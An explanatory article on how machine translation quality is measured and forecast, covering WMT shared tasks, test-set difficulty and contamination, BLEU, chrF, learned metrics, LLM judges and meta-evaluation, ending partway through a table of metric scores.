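# Measuring and forecasting gains in machine translation and other language tasks

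## What a gain in translation quality is

In machine translation, a computer program translates text from one human language into another. Researchers have held shared public tests of it since 2006, and translators were among the first language workers to encounter such programs on the job. Translation is therefore the best-documented case of how fast language models are improving at text work and how that improvement affects the people who do that work for a living.

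"Better" can refer to quality, usefulness or replacement, and people often confuse the three. Quality is a property of the text that the program produces. Usefulness also depends on the translator. It is the time they save in producing a text of the required standard by starting from the machine's draft. Replacement is a change in the labour market, in which clients and employers stop paying a translator at all.

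Suppose a translator spends 40 minutes reading a machine draft of a contract against the original and 20 minutes correcting it. If a new system makes half as many errors, correction drops to 10 minutes, but she still has to read everything because she doesn't know where the remaining errors are. Her total time falls by 17%, from 60 minutes to 50. Whether her agency then employs fewer translators depends on things that no translation test measures, such as whether lower prices bring in more contracts and who is liable for a wrong clause.

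The numbers in that example are invented, but real ones can look similar. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) compared a new translation model with its predecessor on real-world texts, using large language models (LLMs, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots) to mark the errors. Of 5,000 outputs from the older model, 56.0% contained at least one error of meaning and 21.2% omitted or added something. The new model cut the share with omissions or additions by 74%, to about 5.5%. This is a very large gain in quality, but roughly one text in eighteen would still contain an omission or addition, and a translator would have to check every text to find them.

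### Accuracy and fluency

Errors of this kind survive because they often don't show on the surface. Evaluators therefore split quality into two parts. Accuracy is faithfulness to the meaning of the source text. Fluency is grammatical correctness and natural expression in the target language. Take the French sentence *Le médecin n'a pas exclu une opération*:

| English version | Accuracy | Fluency |
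|---|---|---|
| The doctor has not ruled out an operation. | good | good |
| The doctor has ruled out an operation. | wrong | good |
| The doctor has not made exclusion of an operation. | good | poor |

The third version is merely irritating to read, but a reader who knows no French would probably choose the second over it and so believe the opposite of what the doctor said.

Automatic scores can go wrong in the same way. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used two such scores to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. In 145 cases, the chosen translation was in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

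Accuracy and fluency can also improve at different speeds. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-rate English–Russian translations from a 2024 test, which included the output of seven strong machine systems and one human version. They concluded that the best systems may have passed the human translation in accuracy while still trailing it in fluency. This finding is tentative because it rests on one language pair and one human version. If it holds, whether these systems are "as good as a human" depends on whether someone means accuracy or fluency.

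### Why nobody can report a percentage correct

Unlike an arithmetic problem, the French sentence above has more than one right answer. It can be translated as "The doctor has not ruled out surgery" or "The doctor is not ruling out an operation". In a newspaper, "An operation remains possible, according to the doctor" would probably also be acceptable, though a lawyer might object to it. A program that accepted only one stored version would mark good translations wrong.

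Two professionals who translate the same text separately produce different versions, and both can be excellent. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) describes an English–German test that had two human translations, and raters placed both in the top group.

People who judge translations have to judge how good each one is, and their judgments differ. *Hy-MT3* reports an experiment in which ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. Some of that spread is probably because some annotators are stricter than others, but it is wide when strong systems may be only two or three points apart. A score is a true percentage only when it answers a narrower question, such as how often translations keep the "not" in a sentence.

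### Test sets, references and segments

A test set is a fixed collection of source texts that every system being compared must translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an English test set of 113 documents, with about 46,000 words of news, fiction, social media posts, transcribed speech and dialogue. A reference translation is a human translation of a test text that evaluators may compare with the machine's version. A segment is the unit that gets a score, usually a sentence or a paragraph. The WMT25 organisers aimed for segments of around 100 words, which divided the English set into 384 segments.

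A segment-level result concerns one segment. A system-level result is an average over many segments, and it is much more dependable because random errors partly cancel. If one rating is typically off by 15.6 points, the average of 384 independent ratings is off by about 15.6/√384, or 0.8 points. But a fault common to all the ratings, such as a rater's habit of overlooking omissions, does not shrink no matter how many segments the evaluator adds.

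Automatic scores show the same contrast. Kanojia and colleagues tested three of them against human preferences between two translations of a segment, and the scores matched those preferences only 56% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Yet when they ranked 30 systems by a cruder score, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human reference, about nine in ten pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the human ratings. A method can rank systems well and still be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular paragraph needs correction, which is mostly what translators need to know.

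A system's score also depends on how it is averaged. Kanojia and colleagues also entered their selected translations as a competitor in the 2026 tests. When human ratings were averaged over segments, the entry scored 75.8 out of 100 and came thirteenth of 44. When the same ratings were averaged within each document first, it scored 67.4 and came twentieth. The second score was lower because the entry did worst on speech, which made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Each speech transcript counted as both one segment and one document. Neither method is wrong, but switching between them from one year to the next can make a gain of eight points appear or disappear.

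### WMT

Most of these data come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference in 2016. Its central event is a shared task, in which research groups and companies translate the same unseen texts and the organisers compare the results. The 2025 round covered 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the other 24 were LLMs and online translation services whose output the organisers collected.

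The organisers look for recent texts, to reduce the chance that a system was trained on them, and for texts originally written in the source language, because translated text tends to have odd features that distort the results. According to the WMT26 (2026) timetable, they released the test texts on 18 June and closed submissions on 2 July. Human raters then marked errors and gave scores. By early September the organisers had published over 100,000 annotations of 48 systems, and the conference was held in Budapest at the end of October.

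Using new texts every year keeps the test fair, but a rise from 85 one year to 88 the next may reflect easier texts rather than better systems. The definition of a good translation also changes. In 2026 the organisers attached instructions to each text, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or preserve the structure of a web page, and counted failures to follow them as translation errors. A translation that would have earned full marks two years earlier could therefore lose points. The organisers also dropped human reference translations for many language pairs.

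### Three generations of systems

WMT has tested three kinds of translation system. Phrase-based systems, the standard when the tests began, stored short phrases with their likely translations, learned by counting matches in large collections of translated text, and combined the most probable ones. Neural systems took over from 2016, when Google moved its public translation service to them. They use a single network, trained on pairs of sentences, that processes the whole source sentence and generates the translation word by word, which made the output far more fluent. LLMs followed from about 2023. They learn mostly from ordinary text in many languages, and translate because a user asks them to or because developers have trained them further for the purpose.

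The titles of WMT's reports reflect the most recent change, the arrival of LLMs. The 2023 report was subtitled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", and the 2024 one "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine of eleven language pairs. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), one organiser's reading of the 2025 results, ranks neural engines such as Google Translate and DeepL below LLMs on every task.

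By late 2026 the leading machine systems are LLMs or combinations built on them. Kanojia and colleagues list six participants as the strongest, based on the human ratings of the 2026 round. Two are general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and the other four are specialised entries. According to *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), Lumen has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small for a current LLM. Wayfinder combines the output of several models and then checks the result.

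In the November comparison in *Hy-MT3*, which includes newer models, general LLMs that write out some reasoning before they answer took the top places. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 94.1 out of 100, GPT-6.1 Sol 92.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 91.8. Tencent's much smaller translation model reached 88.5 without such reasoning, and Microsoft Translator 71.1. The order at the very top is not very reliable, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges that produced these scores. Under a different judge, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and DeepSeek dropped behind several rivals, but the gap to Microsoft Translator remained. It is therefore safer to conclude that general LLMs with reasoning lead than to name the best one.

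### From texts to jobs

Using test texts to estimate how machine translation will affect employment takes several steps. An evaluator chooses the texts and scores the translations. Scores from several years give a trend, and extending the trend gives a forecast of quality. The forecast is then used to estimate working time saved, and the time saved is used to estimate the effect on jobs. Each step relies on the previous result, so an error in one carries into the next, usually unnoticed. If the texts are too easy, for example, all strong systems score near the top, the trend flattens, and the forecast wrongly shows progress ending because the test can no longer measure improvement.

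Scoring errors can also recur across languages and years. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in every language on WMT's automatic ranking but not with human raters, probably because its developers had used the same automatic score to choose among its candidate translations. The same thing happened in 2025 with Shy-hunyuan-MT. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking could favour systems built this way, and they stopped publishing an automatic ranking for 2026.

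Participants still compute their own automatic rankings. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the 2026 systems with an automatic method before the human results were out. Human translations made from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of the human ratings, translation from scratch came first under both ways of averaging, although raters had not seen every system on the same texts. An analyst who trusted the automatic ranking would have concluded that a dozen machine systems had already overtaken professional translators, and would have based estimates of hours and jobs on that conclusion.

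## Choosing test texts that still separate strong systems

A test set stops separating strong systems when it becomes too easy for them. Suppose nine in ten of its segments are plain sentences that every good system translates without a serious error, and the tenth is hard. System A gets 60% of the hard segments right and system B gets 70%, so over the whole set A scores 96% and B 97%. With 384 segments, the size of the WMT25 English set, the random error on that one-point gap is about 1.3 points, so a fresh sample of texts could easily reverse the order. If all 384 segments were hard, the gap would be ten points with a random error of about 3.4, and B would clearly be ahead.

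A test is saturated when strong systems all score too close to the maximum to be told apart, and WMT had largely reached that point by 2024. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti et al., 2025) examined that year's human scores. Raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. The best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and the best English–Spanish systems made hardly any errors.

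Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, measured how much easier the 2024 texts are than the 2026 ones. They had people rate the same strong system on both, in nine target languages, and counted the segments with at least one major error:

| Target language | WMT24 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
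| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| All nine | 15.8% | 24.0% |

The ratings were done in different months by a slightly different group of raters, which may partly explain why Korean moves in the opposite direction. The overall figure is more reliable than any single row.

The same paper gives a real example of two systems that score almost the same on easy texts. On an extended version of the WMT24 set, Google Translate scores 80.8 and Cohere's North Small Translate scores 80.6. On WMT26, they score 68.2 and 83.6. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers used a trained metric for the old texts and an LLM judge for the new ones. The new texts also include instructions, which a conventional translation service may not be able to use.

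### How WMT25 chose its texts

Kocmi and colleagues describe how the WMT25 organisers tried to make the test harder. To keep the texts new to the systems, the organisers used news from February 2025, threads from the social network Mastodon from March and April, and an amateur story that appeared online in April. The Japanese fiction was less certain to be new to the systems, because the stories date from 1938 and 1942 and had only recently been added to the digital library that hosts them.

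The organisers kept whole documents, or long opening sections, and divided them only at paragraph breaks. This let raters catch errors that can't be seen in a single sentence, such as a character who changes from "he" to "she" halfway through a chapter. Each source language had four or five domains (kinds of text), including school exercises for Czech. They aimed for about 9,000 words per domain so that no domain would dominate the average.

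For news, speech and social media, the organisers collected more than they needed and kept the documents that a model predicted would be hardest to translate. They had too little material in the other domains to select this way. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos per language and cut a clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each. They discarded 90% of the clips at the difficulty step and about two thirds of the rest by hand, which left between 59 and 86 clips per language.

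Raters then scored only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. Identical translations cost money to rate and don't help an evaluator decide which system is better. The changes seem to have worked, since even the top system in a language often scored below 90.

### Predicting difficulty from the source alone

The WMT25 organisers picked the hard documents with a model called sentinel-src-25. Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty as the score that a given system's translation of it into a given language receives, with lower scores meaning harder texts. They trained sentinel-src-25 on human ratings from past WMT rounds but showed it the source texts without the translations, so it could learn only which features of a source tend to go with low scores. The organisers ran it on each paragraph, averaged the predictions over each document and kept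 the documents with the lowest predicted quality.

It picks up more than length. "City get a nice easy draw at home" was among the hardest English texts in the 2024 set, presumably because a translator has to know that City is a football club and that a draw can be a fixture. The single word "Washington" was among the easiest.

Its predictions for individual texts are weak, but they are still useful when an evaluator has thousands of texts and needs a hundred. The researchers measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. They couldn't test the 2025 version this way because its training data included the test, but an earlier version, sentinel-src-24, reached 0.182, compared with 0.121 for counting the words and 0.080 for asking GPT-4o. No method that gives a text one score for all systems and languages could score above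 0.224, so there was little room to do better.

Selecting texts this way introduces its own biases. The model tends to select long texts. Its predictions also fitted Gemini 1.5 Pro less well than other systems, so the chosen texts might be relatively easy for Gemini, though the researchers call this finding preliminary. I think a third problem matters more for comparisons with professionals. A text's difficulty for one machine system correlated at 0.15 to 0.22 with its difficulty for others, but only at 0.11 to 0.14 with its difficulty for a human translator. A test made of texts that are hard for machines therefore probably overstates how well the human translator performs relative to them.

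Hard texts also make comparisons with earlier years misleading. The system that Cohere's researchers rated on both sets hadn't changed, yet its share of segments with a major error rose by half. A successor with a third fewer such segments would have had major errors in about 16% of the 2026 segments, almost exactly the old system's share in 2024, so a graph of the two results would show no progress. Comparisons between domains suffer too. Fiction got the highest scores in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they hadn't selected it for difficulty.

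### Test texts in the training data

A test can also become easy through contamination, which occurs when its texts, often with their reference translations, end up in a model's training data. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect by deliberately contaminating models. They first removed from their tests the examples that already appeared in the public text they were using for training, about one in ten, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on that text. They then continued training from saved copies of the models, mixing in examples from WMT's 2023 test once, 10 times or 100 times.

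Scores are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Training on the test sources together with their references raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller one's by up to about 9. Little of this was real improvement, since the gains were up to 26 points larger on the contaminated 2023 test than on the 2024 test, which was not in the training data. Training on only the sources or only the references had small and inconsistent effects. In three languages that were almost absent from the training data, contamination did not inflate scores.

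BLEU makes the problem look especially bad because it rewards word-for-word recall. A human rater would score a memorised reference roughly the same as any other good translation. But the experiment shows how a false jump can arise. If a developer trains a new model after a test has appeared online, the model's score on that test can rise sharply even if it translates other texts no better.

A test can be contaminated even if nobody leaks the test file. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examined a test in which 32% of the items also occurred in the training data, mostly stock medical phrases such as "be drunk" and "be finely ground". In a simulation, that much overlap raised BLEU from 40.2 to 46.5.

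Leaving a language pair out of training doesn't necessarily protect its test scores from contamination. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, trained a Llama model on test sentences paired with English until it had memorised them. Its BLEU scores then rose by up to 16 points on language pairs it had never seen together, because it had memorised the target sentences, but its scores on a metric that compares meaning mostly fell.

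Evaluators can look for contamination by changing the names in a test set. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, took 200 sentences from a popular test set and replaced people, places and organisations with local ones, keeping the sentence structure. Of 32 models, two lost more than 8 BLEU points when translating the new versions into English. Such a drop suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, since a model may handle unfamiliar names badly. The ranking of the 32 models hardly changed, so contamination can greatly inflate one model's score while leaving the overall order largely intact.

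### Translated sources and the limits of FLORES

The sentences in both of those experiments came from FLORES, probably the best-known test set for large numbers of languages. Its 2021 version had 3,001 English sentences from Wikimedia's news, children's books and travel guides, and professionals translated them into 101 languages. FLORES now covers more than 200. Because every language has the same sentences, an evaluator can test translation between any two of them.

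The drawback is that every source text except the English one is a translation. A translator who turns an English article into German tends to keep some of its sentence structure and to choose safe, standard wording. The evaluator has a system translate this German back into English and compares the output with the English original. This is often easier for the system than translating an article by a German journalist, so the score can overstate how well it handles ordinary German. WMT avoids this by using texts originally written in the source language.

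Test texts translated from English also keep subject matter from the English-speaking world. Chen and colleagues found in two small studies that models translated content about the United States better than content about the region where the language is spoken. An evaluator who tests Hindi translation with sentences about American politics may miss this weakness.

The reference translations can also be flawed. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker each of Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani to check 50 FLORES translations. The claimed quality score for FLORES is above 90%, but the formula behind it was never fully explained. Using a formula they devised themselves, the researchers got scores from 40% for Jinghpaw to 76% for Japanese. Only one of the 50 Jinghpaw sentences was free of errors. Some of the English was nearly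 untranslatable. For example, Jinghpaw is spoken in a part of Myanmar without four seasons and has no native word for "spring". Systems trained on natural, high-quality Jinghpaw did badly on FLORES and much better on the researchers' own test.

Researchers keep using FLORES because they often have no alternative. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) used it because it was the only translation benchmark that includes Esperanto, and added human ratings to compensate. FLORES can show whether a system handles a language at all, but a difference of a few points between two strong systems is weak evidence that one is better.

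### What WMT26 added

WMT covers far fewer languages, but uses new texts each year. The WMT26 plan lists 23 translation directions, including new ones from English into Northern Sámi and two minority languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Low-resource languages like these, which have little training text, leave more room for improvement than German or Spanish. Only 11 of the 16 directions that people rated in 2025 returned in 2026, so an average over all languages covers a different mix each year.

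The 2026 texts came with instructions attached, so they also test how well a system follows instructions. These could specify a glossary or a level of formality, or require the system to reproduce a writer's slang, stretched-out words or excited punctuation. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, gave the instruction both to the models that translated and to the model that chose the best version. A low score can now mean either that the system misunderstood the text or that it ignored the instruction.

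The 2025 test already included images and video, and Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that both would continue. For spoken material, systems receive the video and an automatic transcript that contains errors, but the plan was for raters to judge the translation against the video alone. A text-only system can therefore translate a faulty transcript accurately and still be wrong. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere used their own speech recogniser for the English videos, so their entry's result partly reflects the recogniser's accuracy.

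### Typical texts or hard texts

This selection produces texts that few users would submit. When Cohere's researchers looked for training material, an early version of their model translated more than 90% of the documents without a major error, according to an automatic judge. If a translation agency's documents are similar, a test made of the hardest ones will greatly exaggerate how often its translators encounter major errors. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who collect examples that defeat leading systems in *Last Translation Benchmark*, say explicitly that their results don't estimate a typical user's experience.

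The right test texts depend on the claim being tested. Finding out which of two strong systems is better requires hard texts, because easy ones add almost nothing but noise. But an evaluator who wants to estimate how often users will see an error, or how many hours a translator will save, needs a random sample of the documents those people translate.

An evaluator who can run both should report them separately and record how common hard texts are in real use. In the example at the start of this section, system B beat system A by ten points on hard segments, which made up a tenth of the work. That advantage adds one point to the average user's overall score, but an agency that uses machine translation only for its hardest contracts gets all ten.

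## Scoring translations automatically

Human ratings are too slow for everyday use. In the WMT25 round, Kocmi and colleagues collected 7,182 ratings of English–Japanese translations at about 89 seconds each, or 178 hours of work for one language pair. A developer who tries several changes to a model in a week needs scores within minutes, and three kinds of automatic scoring can provide them. An overlap metric counts the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference translation. A learned metric is a model trained to predict human ratings. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to mark the errors in a translation.

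### BLEU and chrF

BLEU was the default metric in the days of phrase-based systems. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it takes the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄), and counts each n-gram at most as often as the reference contains it. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

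BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the translation. Without the penalty, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was likely to get right. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

Take *Le médecin n'a pas exclu une opération* again, with "The doctor has not ruled out an operation" as the reference, and ignore the full stop:

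| | "The doctor is not ruling out an operation" (correct) | "The doctor has ruled out an operation" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Two-word runs | 3 of 7 | 5 of 6 |
| Three-word runs | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Four-word runs | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.87 |
| BLEU | 0 | 52 |

The correct translation scores 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference, and a single zero makes the product zero. Software usually avoids this by smoothing, for example by counting half a match instead of none. That raises the correct translation's score to 27, but the mistranslation still scores nearly twice as high.

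chrF compares runs of one to six characters instead of words. It uses precision (P), the share of the translation's character runs that occur in the reference, and recall (R), the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation. It averages each over the six lengths and combines them so that recall counts for more:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

"Ruling" now gets some credit for sharing "rul" with "ruled". These partial matches help most in languages such as Czech, where words have many endings. The mistranslation still scores higher than the correct translation, 84 to 71, though the gap is smaller than with BLEU.

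Over a whole test set these accidents partly cancel, because every system loses points for good paraphrases, unless one system paraphrases more freely than its rivals. Overlap metrics also depend heavily on the quality of the reference. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared language pairs in which raters ranked the human reference alone at the top with pairs in which it ranked much lower. chrF's agreement with people was 0.15 lower in the pairs with poor references, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The drop for COMET-22, a learned metric, was only 0.04.

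### Learned metrics

To build COMET-22, researchers started with XLM-RoBERTa, a network already trained on text in about 100 languages. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so "surgery" and "operation" get similar numbers. They gave it a source sentence, a machine translation and a reference, and added layers that combine the three lists into one predicted score. They compared each prediction with the score a person had given that translation, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Most of the human scores came from the WMT rounds of 2017 to 2019. After training, the model can score translations that nobody has rated.

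MetricX-25 starts from a larger network, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and its developers trained it in two stages. The first stage used WMT ratings, standardised to even out differences in scale. The second mixed unstandardised ratings with scores from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professionals mark each error by type and severity. Each training example carried a label for its kind of score, so the model can predict either kind.

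Some learned metrics, such as COMETKiwi, score translations without a reference, which researchers call quality estimation. This is the only option for a text that nobody has translated yet, but the metric can then check the meaning only against the source.

A learned metric can fail on translations unlike those in its training data. At WMT25, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin script when the task asked for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well different evaluators picked out the translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which reaches 100% only if an evaluator finds all of these translations and flags no others. A second human rater reached 86%, Anthropic's Claude 4 reached 73%, and the learned metric COMET-22 reached 42%.

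### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. A typical prompt gives the model the source and the translation, and asks it to quote each error, name its type, call it minor or major, and then give a score from 0 to 100. If the source says that a doctor is not ruling out an operation and the translation reads "The doctor has ruled out an operation", the judge should mark the missing "not" as a major error of meaning. It should mark nothing if the translation reads "The doctor is not ruling out an operation". An evaluator can check a list of errors against the text, which isn't possible with a score alone.

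The wording of the prompt can affect a judge's scores. The WMT25 organisers named the target language in their prompt because a judge may otherwise give a high score to fluent text in the wrong language. TransRubric, the judge that Tencent built for *Hy-MT3*, also receives any instructions that came with the text, so it can penalise a translation that ignores a required glossary.

The main drawbacks are cost and, with commercial models, having to send confidential texts to another company. Garland and Berger (2026) therefore looked for the cheapest models and prompts that still score translations well in *Pterodactyl*. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, uses open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which an agency can run on its own machines. Given a single prompt, these models return a score, a list of errors, suggested corrections and a corrected translation. They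 ranked translation systems more accurately than the learned metrics did.

### Checking a metric against human ratings

Testing how well a metric agrees with people is called meta-evaluation. At the system level, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as human raters. Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them B, A, C, D. The metric orders five of the six pairs as people do, so its accuracy is 83%. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) recommended this measure partly because a metric's scale can differ between languages, which makes ordinary correlations across languages misleading.

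Plain accuracy gives a metric no credit for a pair if it reverses systems A and B, even if the human raters could hardly separate them. WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how certain the human and metric rankings are. For each pair, a statistical test gives a value near 0 if A is clearly better, near 1 if B is clearly better, and near 0.5 if the difference is unclear. If the human ratings give 0.40 and the metric gives 0.55, the pair contributes 1 − |0.40 − 0.55|, or 0.85, where plain accuracy would give 0. A metric that can't tell the systems apart still scores about 0.5. At WMT25, for example, sentinel-src-25, the difficulty model that uses only the source texts, scored 0.509.

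At segment level, evaluators compare different translations of the same segment. Ties are common because two translations may both be free of errors. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that also gives credit for predicting a tie, but this measure doesn't account for the size of a mistake. Suppose raters give three translations 90, 88 and 40. One metric gives them 88, 90 and 40, and another gives them 90, 40 and 88. Both metrics order two of the three pairs correctly, although the first metric's scores are all within two points of the raters' and the second rates the worst translation almost as highly as the best.

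Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, solved this with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For every pair of translations of the same segment, they calculate the difference in human ratings and the difference in metric scores. PDP is the correlation between these two sets of differences over the whole test. In the example, the first metric gets a PDP of almost 1 and the second gets −0.44.

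The researchers also checked PDP on evaluators whose quality they roughly knew. One was a model that sees the translation but not the source, so it can judge fluency but not accuracy. The older accuracy measure ranked it 6th of 26 on English–German, while PDP ranked it 16th. When they entered two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics, PDP ranked them first and second, while the older measure ranked them fifth and eighth. PDP's weakness is that one extreme score can distort it.

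### Results from WMT26

*Hy-MT3* reproduces figures from the 2026 meta-evaluation, which covered eight priority translation directions. The segment-level column is PDP and the system-level column is soft pairwise accuracy:

| Evaluator | Type | Segment level | System level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
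| chrF | overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | learned | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | learned, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The best judges lead at both levels, but by much more at segment level. In the table from Tencent's researchers, the judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, did worse than both chrF and COMET-22, although the researchers write that all LLM judges clearly beat the conventional metrics. Size is probably not the reason, given Guttmann and colleagues' results with smaller models. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* also lists the official findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

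A year earlier, in Lavie and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 was the best judge of systems, at 0.849 against 0.789 for chrF, but chrF and two similar reference-based metrics ranked highest at segment level. Better models probably explain some of the change since then, but WMT also replaced the tie-aware accuracy measure with PDP, so the two years' segment-level figures aren't comparable. The references changed too. WMT (2026) announced that any references for the 2026 task would be machine translations that people had corrected, or that had gone through automatic selection and review. chrF therefore measured similarity to edited machine output, which could favour systems similar to the one that produced the draft.

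### How large a difference has to be

A rise of one point means something different on each metric. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, worked out the equivalents from 6,530 pairs of systems that people had rated, in 94 languages. For each metric, they calculated how large the lead of one system over another must be before human raters agree that it is better in a given share of cases. COMET-22 is on a 100-point scale here:

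| Agreement with raters | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 |

These averages hide a large difference between comparing versions of one system and comparing unrelated systems. People agreed with a two-point BLEU gain about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance, when different teams had built the two systems. The researchers concluded that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems. That advice now looks too strong for chrF, which ranked mostly unrelated systems better than COMET-22 did in both 2025 and 2026. Lavie and colleagues couldn't fully explain the 2025 result.

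The thresholds also date from before LLMs dominated the field. Lavie and colleagues used the WMT25 systems to estimate a stricter threshold, the lead needed for 80% confidence that human ratings also show a statistically significant difference. It was 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 1.7 for COMET-22 and 6.1 for GPT-4.1 as a judge. Much smaller leads, such as 0.87 points for BLEU and 0.66 for chrF, were usually enough for the metric's own scores to differ significantly, so a paper can report a significant gain that people would not notice.

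A common way to test whether a lead is statistically significant is the paired bootstrap. For two systems, A and B, it goes as follows:

1. Score both systems' translations of the same segments, say 384 of them.
2. Draw 384 segments at random, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both systems' scores on that draw and subtract A's from B's. For BLEU, this means adding up the n-gram counts again, because averaging segment scores gives a different result.
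4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,000 times.
5. Sort the 1,000 differences and remove the 25 lowest and the 25 highest. If the remaining range doesn't include zero, the lead is significant at the usual 5% level.

Both systems are scored on the same draw of segments each time, so a draw with many hard segments lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. If the segments come from long documents, drawing whole documents is safer, because segments from the same document tend to share problems.

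Suppose B leads by 1.2 chrF points and the range runs from 0.2 to 2.2. The lead is significant, so it probably doesn't depend on which segments happened to be in the test. But it is less than half of the 2.8 points that usually go with a clear human preference. Adding more segments would narrow the range but not increase the lead.

### Tuning to the metric

All of this assumes that developers haven't built their systems to score well on the metric, but many have. They reward a model for high scores during training, or generate several translations and keep the highest-scoring one.

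A calculation shows why this inflates scores. Suppose a system writes ten translations of each segment and keeps the one with the highest metric score. The true quality of the ten varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the metric's errors vary independently by the same amount. On average, the chosen translation scores about 11 points above a typical candidate but is only about 5.5 points better. The rest of the gain in score comes from choosing translations that the metric overrates.

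Shy-hunyuan-MT, which did considerably worse with human raters than in the WMT25 automatic ranking, had come first automatically in all but one language pair. The ranking averaged three learned metrics and two LLM judges with equal weight, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives the separate scores. These are the ones for English–Czech:

| | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
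|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL (learned) | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| XCOMET-XL (learned) | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| MetricX-24 (learned, nearer zero is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A (judge) | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Combined rank | 1.0 | 3.4 |

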